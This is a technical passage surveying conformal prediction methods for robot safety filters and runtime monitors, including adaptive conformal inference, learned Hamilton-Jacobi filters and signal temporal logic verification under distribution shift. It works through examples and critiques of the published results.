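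The method's weak point is finding a valid κ. The value calculated from the system's smoothness grows exponentially with the length of the run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating this sensitivity from data instead, though this lowers confidence somewhat. Their tests used κ = 0.8 for the pendulum, 0.3 for the maze and 0.6 for a quadcopter, and only the maze value is within the one-third limit for convergence.

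The quadcopter test required flying between wide columns. Calibrating once gave a margin of 0.671, which made the controller so cautious that the quadcopter got stuck on the way. A large margin made the quadcopter stop and start, and these abrupt manoeuvres increased the model error, which appeared to justify a large margin. Recalibrating repeatedly reduced the margin until the quadcopter could pass safely.

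### A region for the robot's next pose

Hsu and Tsukamoto's equations include no random disturbances, so the same command in the same state always has the same effect. On a real floor, bumps and wheel slip make the outcome vary. In *Lies We Can Trust*, Marques, Ghaffari and Berenson (2025) account for both this randomness and incomplete knowledge of the true motion. Their method, CLAPS, uses a model that predicts the robot's next pose (position and heading) and estimates the uncertainty. For each action, CLAPS returns a region that contains the real pose with probability at least 1−α.

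The shape of the region matters because errors in heading and position are linked. A robot that turns slightly too much follows a different arc, so its possible end points form a banana shape, and an ellipsoid around the banana includes a lot of empty space. CLAPS describes the error by the steady motion e, in the robot's own frame, that would carry it from the predicted pose to the real one. The score is

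s = √(eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e),

where Σ is the model's estimate of how much e varies and in which directions. The region that the rank rule gives is an ellipsoid in terms of e, but it bends into a banana when converted back to positions and headings.

In the wall example, a controller could reject any action whose region reaches the line. The region changes with each action, whereas Hsu and Tsukamoto's q is the same for gentle and violent commands. The guarantee covers only one step, which lasted half a second in the tests, and it assumes that the robot's starting state is known exactly. By the union bound, covering five seconds with a total error rate of 10 percent would take ten steps with an error rate of 1 percent each.

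The quadrotor controller of Vahs and colleagues reduces uncertainty by improving its estimates about the string during flight, but the simulated flights don't include effects missing from the controller's equations.

Marques and colleagues tested CLAPS on two small wheeled robots, a simulated JetBot and a real MBot, with a target coverage of 90 percent. For the JetBot, they used 40,500 calibration steps and 625 test situations, each simulated 100,000 times with random disturbances. For the MBot, they used 237 calibration steps, about two minutes of driving, and 4,511 test steps. The table lists the average size of each region relative to CLAPS.

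| Method | JetBot coverage | JetBot size | MBot coverage | MBot size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 82.7% | 0.47 | 70.6% | 0.27 |
| Uncertainty fitted to recorded errors | 89.2% | 3.06 | 87.4% | 0.08 |
| Conformal, plain distance | 89.9% | 2,137 | 90.5% | 2.09 |
| Conformal, ellipsoid | 91.2% | 2.86 | 91.8% | 1.30 |
| CLAPS | 90.0% | 1 | 90.4% | 1 |

CLAPS had the smallest regions of the conformal methods on both robots. Plain distance did very badly on the JetBot, probably because it used one radius for both position and heading. CLAPS's advantage over the ellipsoid was much smaller on the MBot, which moved slowly and whose heading was less uncertain.

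The MBot results also show that CLAPS was far from the tightest possible method. The fitted uncertainty had no guarantee and fell 2.6 percentage points short of the 90 percent target, but its regions were about one-twelfth the size of those from CLAPS. A conformal correction to the fitted shape would probably have reached the target with much smaller regions than CLAPS, though this would have required separate data for fitting and calibration.

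The MBot's calibration and test steps came from one shuffled set of recordings, which nearly guaranteed that they were exchangeable. The result is therefore little evidence that coverage would hold on a different floor or with worn wheels. In both tests, the robots carried out preset or random actions, so the results also don't show whether coverage would hold once a controller used the prediction regions to choose actions.

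## A safety filter that adjusts its threshold while the robot runs

A margin calibrated before a run may be too small once the floor is wet, the wheels are worn or a new controller drives differently. Adaptive conformal inference widens or narrows the margin during the run by comparing each prediction with the outcome, which the robot observes a moment later. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for data that change over time in unknown ways.

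### Correcting the margin after every prediction

The method replaces the fixed error rate α in the rank rule with a working rate αₜ, which changes at every step t. A lower working rate selects a higher-ranked error and so gives a larger margin. Let errₜ be 1 if the outcome of step t fell outside the prediction region and 0 if it fell inside. The next working rate is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where the step size λ sets how strongly the method reacts. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, an error lowers the working rate by 0.0095 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.0005. One error therefore takes 19 correct steps to undo, or about a second at 20 steps a second.

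The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After T steps with E errors, the working rate is α₁ + λ(αT − E). It can't fall below −λ, because a working rate below zero makes the margin infinite, which rules out another error until the rate has risen again. So α₁ + λ(αT − E) ≥ −λ, which rearranges to

E/T ≤ α + (α₁ + λ)/(λT).

The last term shrinks as the run gets longer, and the error rate settles at α or below. The argument uses only the number of errors, so it holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary.

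Gibbs and Candès bound how far the error rate can land above or below the target, using the larger of α₁ and 1 − α₁ in place of α₁. If the working rate starts at 0.05, their bound allows an error rate of up to 14.6 percent over the first 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds at 20 steps a second. But the larger term is needed only for the limit below the target. The one-sided bound above the target uses α₁ and allows at most 5.6 percent, or 56 errors.

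An error rate of about 15 percent is still possible later in a run. Suppose the robot leaves a crowd and enters a corridor that gradually empties, so its predictions keep getting more accurate. After 1,900 steps (95 seconds) without an error, the working rate reaches 1 and the margin has almost disappeared. If the robot then meets another crowd, the bound allows 151 errors in the next 1,000 steps. More than 100 of them could come in a row, and the margin would then be too small for over five seconds.

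*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A filter that used an infinite margin on 19 of every 20 steps and no margin on the twentieth would satisfy it. The errors could also all occur when a person is close.

A larger step size λ makes the method react faster but also makes the margin fluctuate more. In a simplified model of changing conditions, Gibbs and Candès derive a limit on how far the error rate at a single step strays from the target. The limit is tightest at λ = √(2m), where m is the average change in the ideal working rate from one step to the next. A step size of 0.01 therefore suits conditions in which the ideal rate changes by an average of about 0.00005 per step, but a robot's designers rarely know this average in advance.

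Their tests used a step size of 0.005 and a coverage target of 90 percent. In one test, they predicted the vote in about 3,000 US counties on the night of the 2020 presidential election, with the counties sorted by time zone. Coverage with a fixed threshold dropped sharply when the results moved to a new zone, while coverage with the adaptive threshold stayed close to 90 percent. The adaptive method still needs a good score, however. In a test on share prices, its coverage swung widely when the score was the plain error instead of the error divided by its expected size.

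### Dodging a frisbee

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* applies the update to a drone that must avoid a flying frisbee. The drone replans 20 times a second and looks ten steps ahead, so it can measure the error of its longest prediction only half a second later. At each step it compares the frisbee's position with the predictions it made one to ten steps earlier, and updates a separate margin for each interval. The planner also replaces the infinite margin with a finite limit, based on how far an obstacle can move off course in one step.

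As with the planner for pedestrians, the guarantee depends on the one-step margins and requires a permitted plan at every step. In 1,000 simulated throws with a target error rate of 5 percent, the planner met this condition in only 80.9 percent of throws, and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of those. A method that assumes bell-shaped errors found a plan in 97.6 percent of throws and also avoided the frisbee in all of those, though it kept the drone further away. The paper attributes the failures to find a plan to sudden jumps in the margin when the step size is too large. The planner already ran ten step sizes in parallel, from 0.0008 to 0.13, and gave more weight to those that had recently worked well.

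A throw is also very short for a long-run guarantee. In a three-second throw, the drone makes 60 one-step predictions. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the bound allows nine errors, a rate of 15 percent, and a single error could lead to a collision.

### Estimating whether failure can still be avoided

A robot's safety depends on its speed as well as its distance from obstacles, because a faster robot needs more room to stop. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, accounts for both. It gives each state a value equal to the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if it acts as safely as possible. A high value means the state is safe, and a negative value means the robot can no longer avoid failure.

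Suppose the warehouse robot drives towards a wall at 1.5 m/s. It needs 0.75 m to stop, so at a distance of 1 m its value is 0.25 m. At 0.5 m the value is −0.25 m, although the robot hasn't touched anything yet.

Exact calculations divide the possible states into a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) puts the practical limit at seven variables. For larger problems, engineers train a neural network to estimate Q(y, u), the value of taking action u in state y and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The state's value, V(y), is the highest Q over all actions, and the backup controller takes the action with the highest Q. For a robot with a camera, a latent world model can supply y.

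A safety filter can hand control to the backup controller whenever the task controller proposes an action with Q below a fixed threshold ε. But the network tends to be least accurate in states that were rare in its training data, and a fixed threshold doesn't allow for that.

### How Adaptive Conformal Filtering works

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, add a margin to the threshold and adjust it during the run. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), was published in April 2026. One step after each action, the robot is in a new state y′, and the filter calculates a revised value for the action it has just taken:

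R = (1 − γ) l(y) + γ min(l(y), V(y′)).

Here l(y) is the distance to the nearest obstacle before the action, and γ is a discount factor, set to 0.98 in the tests. The nonconformity score is

s = max(0, Q(y, u) − R).

Only overestimates of safety count, much as in the egocentric score for pedestrians. The rank rule, with the current working rate, turns the scores recorded so far into a margin q. The task controller's next action goes ahead only if

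Q(y, u) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) l(y).

Otherwise the backup controller acts. To see why the rule has this form, suppose that the overestimate is at most q, so that R is at least Q(y, u) − q. From its definition, R is at most (1 − γ) l(y) + γV(y′). Together these give

V(y′) ≥ (Q(y, u) − q − (1 − γ) l(y))/γ,

and the rule permits only actions for which the right-hand side is at least ε.

If the nearest obstacle is 2 units away and ε is 0.1, the threshold is q + 0.138. An action with an estimated value of 0.5 passes when q is 0.3 but not when recent errors have raised q to 0.4. After too many errors, q becomes infinite and the backup controller takes over, regardless of what the task controller proposes.

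Huriot and colleagues use the bound on the error rate to prove that, in the long run, the next learned value is at or above this lower bound in at least 1 − α of all steps. They conclude that the value will stay above ε in the same share of the task controller's steps, but the theorem doesn't support that because it averages over all steps, including the backup controller's. In one of their tests with α = 0.2, the task controller ran for about 576 of 1,000 steps. If all 200 permitted errors fell on those steps, the error rate for the task controller's steps would be about 35 percent.

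A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns learned values, not true safety. The filter compares the network's output with the same network's output a step later, never with what happens to the robot. If the network treats a glass door as open space, both outputs will be high and will agree, so the score will be zero and the margin will shrink as the robot approaches the glass. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the learned value go along with changes in true safety. This is plausible when the robot's motion becomes erratic, but not when its camera misses a hazard.

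The theorem doesn't guarantee that the backup controller is safe either. That controller comes from the same learned values, and Huriot and colleagues describe it only as the safest one available.

### Two simulated cars

Huriot and colleagues first tested ACoFi on a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves forward and is controlled only by steering. The filter received overhead images of the car and had to keep it away from two round obstacles. The task controller steered straight for the goal without accounting for the obstacles. In three of the four conditions, random disturbances that were absent from training changed the car's speed, its steering or both.

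The target error rate was 20 percent, and the step size was 0.05. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A low-value step is one where the learned value was at most ε = 0.1.

| Disturbance | Low-value steps: no filter | Low-value steps: fixed threshold | Low-value steps: ACoFi | Backup steps: fixed threshold | Backup steps: ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
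| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer low-value steps in every condition, and the car always reached its goal. The guarantee accounts for little of this, since it would have allowed about 120 errors per run. Most errors probably happened far from the obstacles, where overestimating safety does no harm. ACoFi also used the backup controller more often, so a higher fixed threshold might have produced similar results.

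The second test gives better evidence that adapting the threshold helps. A car from Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard simulations for safe reinforcement learning, had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Without a filter, the car reached 5.9 goals in 1,000 steps on average and had 287 low-value steps. With a fixed threshold, the car had 140 low-value steps and used the backup controller for 435 steps. With ACoFi at α = 0.2, it had 36 low-value steps and used the backup controller slightly less, for 424 steps, so ACoFi must have intervened at more useful moments.

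Both filters cut the number of goals the car reached to about 1.2 per run, a fifth of the number without a filter. Stricter targets for ACoFi further reduced the number of low-value steps, to 20 at α = 0.1, where the car reached 0.8 goals. Huriot and colleagues don't report how often the cars hit an obstacle, so neither test shows how well a high learned value corresponds to real safety.

### Checking the filter before the run

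Other researchers calibrate Hamilton-Jacobi filters in advance. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* uses a conformal threshold to detect situations unfamiliar to the world model, and steers the robot away from them. This could prevent the network from mistaking a new hazard for free space. Huriot and colleagues object that the filter also keeps the robot out of unfamiliar but harmless places.

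*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) gives a safety guarantee for the robot's true state over a limited time. It uses conformal prediction to bound the error in the robot's estimate of its state, then includes that bound when calculating the safe region. The filter also allows for outside disturbances within a known limit.

Hu checks a complete filter, including its backup controller, by simulating it many times. The filter is meant to keep a car from colliding with someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and may be heading for any of nine places. The car assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it as the person moves. These probabilities make up the car's belief, and a belief-space filter calculates its value from both the belief and the positions. It can then ignore movements that have become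 implausible, which lets the car drive less cautiously. If the probabilities are wrong, however, the filter may ignore the movement that causes a collision.

In 20,000 simulated encounters, the crossing person followed a policy trained to mislead the car. The car hit the person or left the road in 438 of these encounters. Hu uses this count to derive a safety rate of at least 97.34 percent, with a one in 100,000 chance that the simulations were misleadingly favourable. In 338 of the unsafe encounters, the person had moved in a way that the car had ruled out.

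Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the car would make this kind of mistake. The classifier rejected 4.67 percent of starting situations in a separate test. Of 20,000 new encounters that began in accepted situations, 107 were unsafe, and the guaranteed safety rate rose to 99.21 percent. In a rejected situation, the car would return control to its driver or switch to a more cautious filter.

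This guarantee covers the outcome of a whole ten-second encounter, so it is more useful to a passenger than a long-run average of learned values. But it applies only to the simulated car and to one fixed policy for the other person. Hu argues that less hostile people should cause fewer failures, which is likely but not guaranteed. The check also can't account for conditions that change afterward.

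### When a near miss counts as much as a crash

The adaptive update depends only on whether an error occurred. A prediction that was a centimetre too optimistic lowers the working rate by as much as one that led to a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this severity-blindness. They warn that when a robot is already in serious danger, its situation may worsen faster than the margin can grow.

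Their method, published in May 2026, replaces errₜ with a weighted loss:

Lₜ = errₜ(1 + βcₜ).

The cost cₜ is zero while the robot stays within its safety limits and rises to 1 for the worst possible violation. The number β sets how much severity matters, and β = 0 gives the ordinary method. With α = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and β = 100, a harmless error still takes 19 correct steps to undo. An error that leads to a violation with a cost of 0.1 takes 219 steps, or 11 seconds at 20 steps a second. One that leads to the worst possible violation takes more than a minute and a half.

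The rest of the controller works like the filters above. A model predicts the safety score each command would lead to. Higher scores are safer, and zero is the safety limit. The controller permits only commands whose predicted score is at least the margin q. If the real score falls below zero, the prediction was too high by more than q, so every violation is also an error. Unlike in ACoFi, the score comes from the robot's measured state, so the guarantee applies to real violations.

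The average loss approaches α by the same argument as for the ordinary update. Each error adds at least 1 to the total loss, so violations occur in at most a fraction α of steps in the long run. Each violation adds at least β times its cost, so the average cost per step is at most α/β. A team can choose α to limit how often violations happen and β to limit how much harm they do. The permitted error rate also falls when errors become more harmful. For example, if β is 100 and the average cost per error is 0.01, the long-run error rate is half of α.

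Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control problems whose conditions changed over time. They chose goals that would push each system towards its safety limits. The table shows results for MountainCar, in which a car on a hilly track earned a higher task score for going faster. Each run had 10,000 steps, and β was 100.

| α | Method | Steps with a violation | Average cost | Limit on average cost (α/β) | Task score |
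|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ordinary | 23.37% | 0.02081 | – | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | weighted | 4.85% | 0.00410 | 0.005 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | ordinary | 5.98% | 0.00376 | – | 2.06 |
| 0.1 | weighted | 1.53% | 0.00079 | 0.001 | 1.91 |
| 0.01 | ordinary | 0.89% | 0.00023 | – | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | weighted | 0.30% | 0.00007 | 0.0001 | 1.88 |

At the same α, the weighted method had far fewer violations and a much lower average cost, but a slightly lower task score. Its cost was between 70 and 82 percent of the guaranteed limit, so the limit is close enough to real behaviour to be useful for design.

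However, the ordinary method with α = 0.01 beat the weighted method with α = 0.1 on all three measures, so the weighted method's advantage at equal α on this problem may come mostly from being stricter overall. A team could get a similar effect by lowering α. The table's results also come from a single random seed. Faster recovery is a better argument for the weighting. In an excerpt from another problem, an oscillator whose behaviour changed during the run, the weighted method returned to the safe region after one violation, while the ordinary method had ten over the same period.

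The guarantees also require the controller to find a permitted command at every step. This is hardest just after a serious violation, when the margin may be as large as the biggest possible prediction error. Wu and colleagues suggest keeping an emergency manoeuvre available, such as braking or hovering. Recovery was easy in MountainCar because a single command could change the car's speed by about six times its speed limit. A real robot sliding towards a wall may have no command that keeps it safe at the next step.

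### A margin that varies with the robot's state

An adaptive margin can also waste space if it is the same size everywhere and treats errors in both directions alike. In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) address this in a controller based on control barrier functions. They use quantile regression, which fits a lower and an upper limit to the errors instead of their average. The two limits can be at different distances from the prediction, and both can change with the robot's state. The adaptive update then moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount.

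Zhou and colleagues simulated a mobile robot and a quadrotor that had to pass an obstacle while random disturbances pushed them off course. They tested each robot in 100 trials under each of three types of disturbance, with a target error rate of 5 percent. Without a margin, the mobile robot always hit the obstacle, and the quadrotor avoided it in 40 to 45 percent of trials. With either a symmetric adaptive margin or the new one, both robots were safe in every trial.

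The new margin let the robots pass closer to obstacles. In each set of 100 trials, the mobile robot's smallest clearance was between 0.3 and 0.6 percent of the obstacle's radius, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 percent for the symmetric margin. With so little clearance, even small effects that the simulation omits could cause a collision, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 percent even though all 100 trials were safe.

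One of the three types of disturbance was meant to vary over time. At each step, the simulator chose at random between bell-shaped and uniform noise. Because the odds were the same at every step, the noise always came from the same mixture, so the trials don't test how the controller would perform if conditions shifted partway through a run.

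## Predicting violations of a written rule when conditions change

The safety scores so far have mostly been single quantities, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Many real rules combine several quantities and involve time. For example, a robot arm may have to show a box to an inspector, move slowly while near the inspector, and then put the box down on a target. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such rules. A program can compute from a recorded run whether the robot followed the rule and by what margin, and conformal prediction can bound that margin before the run is over.

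### From a rule to a number

An STL rule starts from inequalities about a single moment, such as "the distance d to the nearest person is at least 2 m". The words "and", "or" and "not" combine them, and three operators add time. "Always" requires a condition to hold throughout an interval, "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment in the interval, and "until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. "Stay at least 2 m from people for the next 5 seconds" becomes

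G[0,5] (d ≥ 2),

where G stands for "always".

The robustness value measures the margin by which a run follows or breaks the rule. For an inequality, it is the amount to spare, here d − 2. "Always" and "and" take the smallest of the values they combine, "eventually" and "or" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. The robot followed the rule if the value is positive and broke it if the value is negative.

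Suppose the distances, measured once a second from now, are 3.6, 3.4, 2.9, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 m. The amounts to spare are 1.6, 1.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 m, so the robustness value is 0.6 m. If the closest distance had been 1.8 m, the value would have been −0.2 m, whether the robot stayed that close for one second or five. With the original distances, if the rule also required the robot to come within 1 m of a loading bay and it got within 0.7 m, that part and the whole rule would both have a value of 0.3 m.

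If a rule covers both distance and speed, its robustness value depends on the choice of units, as Hsu and Tsukamoto's error score does. The value also doesn't show how soon a violation will happen. A separate measure, time robustness, counts how long the rule will stay satisfied or broken. Both measures need a rule written in measurable quantities. If nobody can write one, a team can train a monitor on examples that people flag.

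### Predicting the value before the run is over

Lindemann and colleagues distinguish offline verification, which checks a system before it is used, from online verification, which checks a run in progress. Partway through a run, the robot may not yet have satisfied or broken the rule, so a predictive monitor extends the run with a predicted trajectory and computes the robustness value of the whole run. The prediction may be too optimistic, so the monitor also needs a margin for error.

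*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) tested such monitors on a simulated F-16 aircraft and a simulated car. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, improved them and extended them to changed conditions. Their direct method uses the error in the robustness value itself as the nonconformity score:

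s = predicted robustness − true robustness.

The rank rule gives a margin q such that the true value is at least the predicted value minus q with probability at least 1−α. The monitor raises an alarm if this lower bound is not positive.

The indirect method bounds the errors in the predicted states. It obtains a radius for every future step from a single score per run, as in the planners for pedestrians, whereas the 2022 version divided α among the steps. The monitor then computes the robustness value from the worst position within each radius. The rule must first be rewritten without "not", because negation would turn a lower bound into an upper one. Every rule can be rewritten this way.

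The table applies the indirect method to the distances above, now treated as predictions. The radii are invented for the example.

| Seconds from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted distance (m) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Radius (m) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Worst-case amount to spare (m) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The worst-case robustness value is −0.1 m, so the indirect monitor raises an alarm. If the direct method's margin is 0.4 m, its lower bound is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 m, so it raises no alarm. The direct method is usually less cautious because it needs to cover only the error in the final robustness value. The indirect method shows when the robot may break the rule, in this case five seconds ahead, and which part it may break if the rule has several. Zhao and colleagues offer a version that bounds the error in each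 inequality instead of each position, which can be less cautious than assuming the worst position.

Both guarantees limit only the share of all runs in which the robot breaks the rule without an alarm. If α is 5 percent and the alarm sounds in half of all runs, up to 10 percent of the silent runs could still break the rule. Unlike the warning system of Luo and colleagues, these monitors have no separate limit on the share of rule-breaking runs they miss.

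### Safe, unsafe or undecided

*Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts robustness directly, without first predicting a trajectory. Its neural network uses quantile regression, like the controller of Zhou and colleagues, to estimate a low and a high limit for the robustness values that could follow from the current state. Calibration then adjusts both limits. The monitor classifies the state as safe if the whole interval is above zero and as unsafe if the whole interval is below zero. If the interval contains zero, the monitor does not classify the state as either. The calculation takes microseconds, whereas simulating many possible futures would be too slow during operation.

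The same paper describes separate calibration for runs that follow the rule and runs that break it, which guarantees coverage in each group. The table compares this with ordinary calibration at a target coverage of 90 percent. To find the correct answers, Cairoli and colleagues simulated 500 runs from each test state. "Undecided" is the share of states that were clearly safe or unsafe but that the monitor did not classify as either. "Wrong" is the share that the monitor misclassified, in every case as safe when they were not. The robustness values were scaled to run from −1 to 1, and the true width is the width of the range containing the middle 90 percent of simulated values.

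| System | True width | Width: ordinary | Width: separate | Undecided: ordinary | Undecided: separate | Wrong: ordinary | Wrong: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia pump | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Heated tank | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Three moving agents, distance | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 27% | 60% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Three moving agents, time | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2.03 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

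The test with moving agents is the closest to a robot problem. Two agents try to reach their goal while a third gets in their way, and all three must keep a safe distance from one another. The ordinary intervals for distance were about three times as wide as the true range, perhaps partly because the monitor received the agents' positions but not their speeds. Cairoli and colleagues add that many states were close to a violation, so even a small error could make it unclear whether the rule would be violated.

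Separate calibration removed most or all of the wrong answers but left more states undecided. In the time test, violations were so rare that the intervals became wider than the entire scale, and the monitor never reached a decision. The same shortage of dangerous examples limits driver warnings, and separate calibration at least makes it visible. Another variant calibrates each state on the ten most similar recorded states. For the anaesthesia pump, it narrowed the average interval from 0.32 to 0.24 and reduced wrong answers from 3.5 to 0.5 percent.

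A team can also combine monitors for two rules without retraining either network, most simply by taking the union of their intervals. If each interval has 90 percent coverage, the union is guaranteed only 80 percent, although Cairoli and colleagues state that it keeps the coverage of the individual intervals. The guarantee is lower because the combined robustness value is the lower of the two rules' values, and each interval could fail in exactly the cases where its own rule has the lower value. In the tests with two or four rooms or genes, the union still covered more than 90 percent of values. Combining the two networks' outputs before calibrating restores the full guarantee and gave narrower intervals on average.

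All of these monitors require the robot's state. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) uses only camera images. Its networks estimate the chance that a simulated racing car will still be on the track some steps later, and conformal prediction bounds the average error of that estimate within groups of similar predictions. However, the published algorithm seems to use too low a rank. With 100 scores and α = 0.1, it takes the 46th smallest score, but the rank rule requires the 91st.

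### What a limited shift costs

Cairoli and colleagues calibrated on states drawn independently, but a monitor in use receives successive states from the same run. When they tested on such sequences, some prediction intervals were slightly too narrow and others slightly too wide. The change in conditions is larger when a robot moves from a simulator to a real building.

Total variation distance is a common measure of such changes. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At a distance of 0.03, no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points. This includes the event that the error stays within the margin, so if the new case is independent of the calibration cases, a shift of ε lowers coverage by at most ε. A margin with 95 percent coverage still has at least 92 percent after a shift of 0.03. Only the shift in the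 scores matters, so a change of wall colour doesn't lower coverage if it doesn't affect the errors.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that also covers dependent cases and gradual drift. They give each calibration case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and select the margin by weighted rank. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

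where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases. With 99 equally weighted cases and a shift of 0.03, the formula allows a loss of up to 5.9 points, about twice the limit from the simpler argument.

The formula is more useful for drift. If the distribution moves by 0.0001 with each new case, the bound on the loss of coverage with 999 equally weighted calibration cases is about 10 percentage points, mostly because of the oldest cases. If each case counts 1 percent less than the next more recent one, the bound falls to 2 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that such weights do not lower the guaranteed coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable. The margin will vary more, though, because it depends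 mainly on the latest hundred or so cases. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 percent target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it.

Zhao and colleagues compensate for a shift in advance by choosing a larger margin. They assume that the shift is at most ε. For total variation distance, their formula gives the rank

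⌈(K+1)(1−α+ε)⌉,

which is the ordinary rank rule with α − ε in place of α. The table applies it to the warehouse robot's 99 recorded errors with α = 0.05.

| Limit on the shift (ε) | Error used as the margin | Margin | Minimum number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest | 0.43 m | 19 |
| 0.03 | 98th smallest | 0.71 m | 49 |
| 0.04 | largest | 1.10 m | 99 |
| 0.05 | none | infinite | no number is enough |

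In the 4 m aisle, the robot can pass a worker only if the margin is at most 0.9 m. It can still pass with a shift of 0.03, but not with a shift of 0.04. The 98th smallest error also protects the team against an unlucky calibration set, but it can't fully protect against both that and a shift, because allowing for the shift uses up the extra coverage.

A limit of a few hundredths is very strict. Zhao and colleagues tested their monitors on a simulated robot arm with the rule about the box and the inspector. The box started anywhere in a square with 20 cm sides, and for the test runs they moved this square by 1 cm in each of two directions. That move alone gives a total variation distance of 0.0975 between the old and new distributions of starting positions. The estimated shift in the direct method's scores was smaller, at 0.051. The test used a target error rate of 20 percent, but at a target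 of 5 percent, even this smaller shift would have made the margin infinite.

The F-16 simulation is the clearest example of why the correction can be necessary. The rule required the aircraft to stay at or above 60 feet. Zhao and colleagues added noise to one recorded flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They used 2,000 calibration flights and repeated the experiment 50 times. The direct method reached the 80 percent target only with the corrected margin. The indirect method reached it even without the correction because it was already more conservative than necessary.

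Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested their monitor on a simulated swarm of five drones, one of which had to avoid 14 obstacles and reach its goal. Lowering the swarm's reference speed from 6 to 5.9 produced an estimated distribution shift of 0.172. To meet a target error rate of 20 percent despite this shift, the monitor had to run the rank rule at an error rate of 2.8 percent. Its coverage was centred above 80 percent over 50 repetitions. The paper's logic can also express rules about links between drones, for example that a drone must always be able to reach a ground observer quickly through another drone.

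In these tests, the shift limit ε came from comparing runs under the old and new conditions, with 800 runs of each kind for the arm. A team with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on them and wouldn't need the limit. Zhao and colleagues say they estimated the shift only to validate the method, and that in practice ε can serve as a tuning parameter. Using ε this way makes the monitor more cautious, but the error rate is known only if someone can justify the chosen value.

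### Unfamiliar conditions and dangerous ones

Another response to changed conditions is to raise an alarm whenever the input looks unlike the training data. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that unfamiliar input does not necessarily mean the system is unsafe. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the motion became very unlike the training data while the robustness value stayed high, because the network coped with the new conditions. An alarm for unfamiliar input would have stopped a working system. Such an alarm could also miss a crash in familiar surroundings.

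Their monitor, published in April 2025, therefore predicts the robustness value in all conditions. It uses the last five steps to predict the next five and raises an alarm if the predicted value is below the current margin. The adaptive update of Gibbs and Candès adjusts this margin during the run and doesn't require the shift to be limited. But a larger margin doesn't improve a bad prediction, and it causes false alarms.

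Incremental learning is meant to improve the predictions themselves. The monitor saves the cases with large errors, groups similar ones and trains an additional predictor for each group. During later runs, it uses the predictor whose training cases most resemble the current motion. It keeps the original predictor because retraining can erase what a network has learned. In one example, a retrained network predicted a small car's path better at corners but worse on the straights. The new predictors take time to train, so when the robot first encounters new conditions, the monitor relies on the adaptive margin alone.

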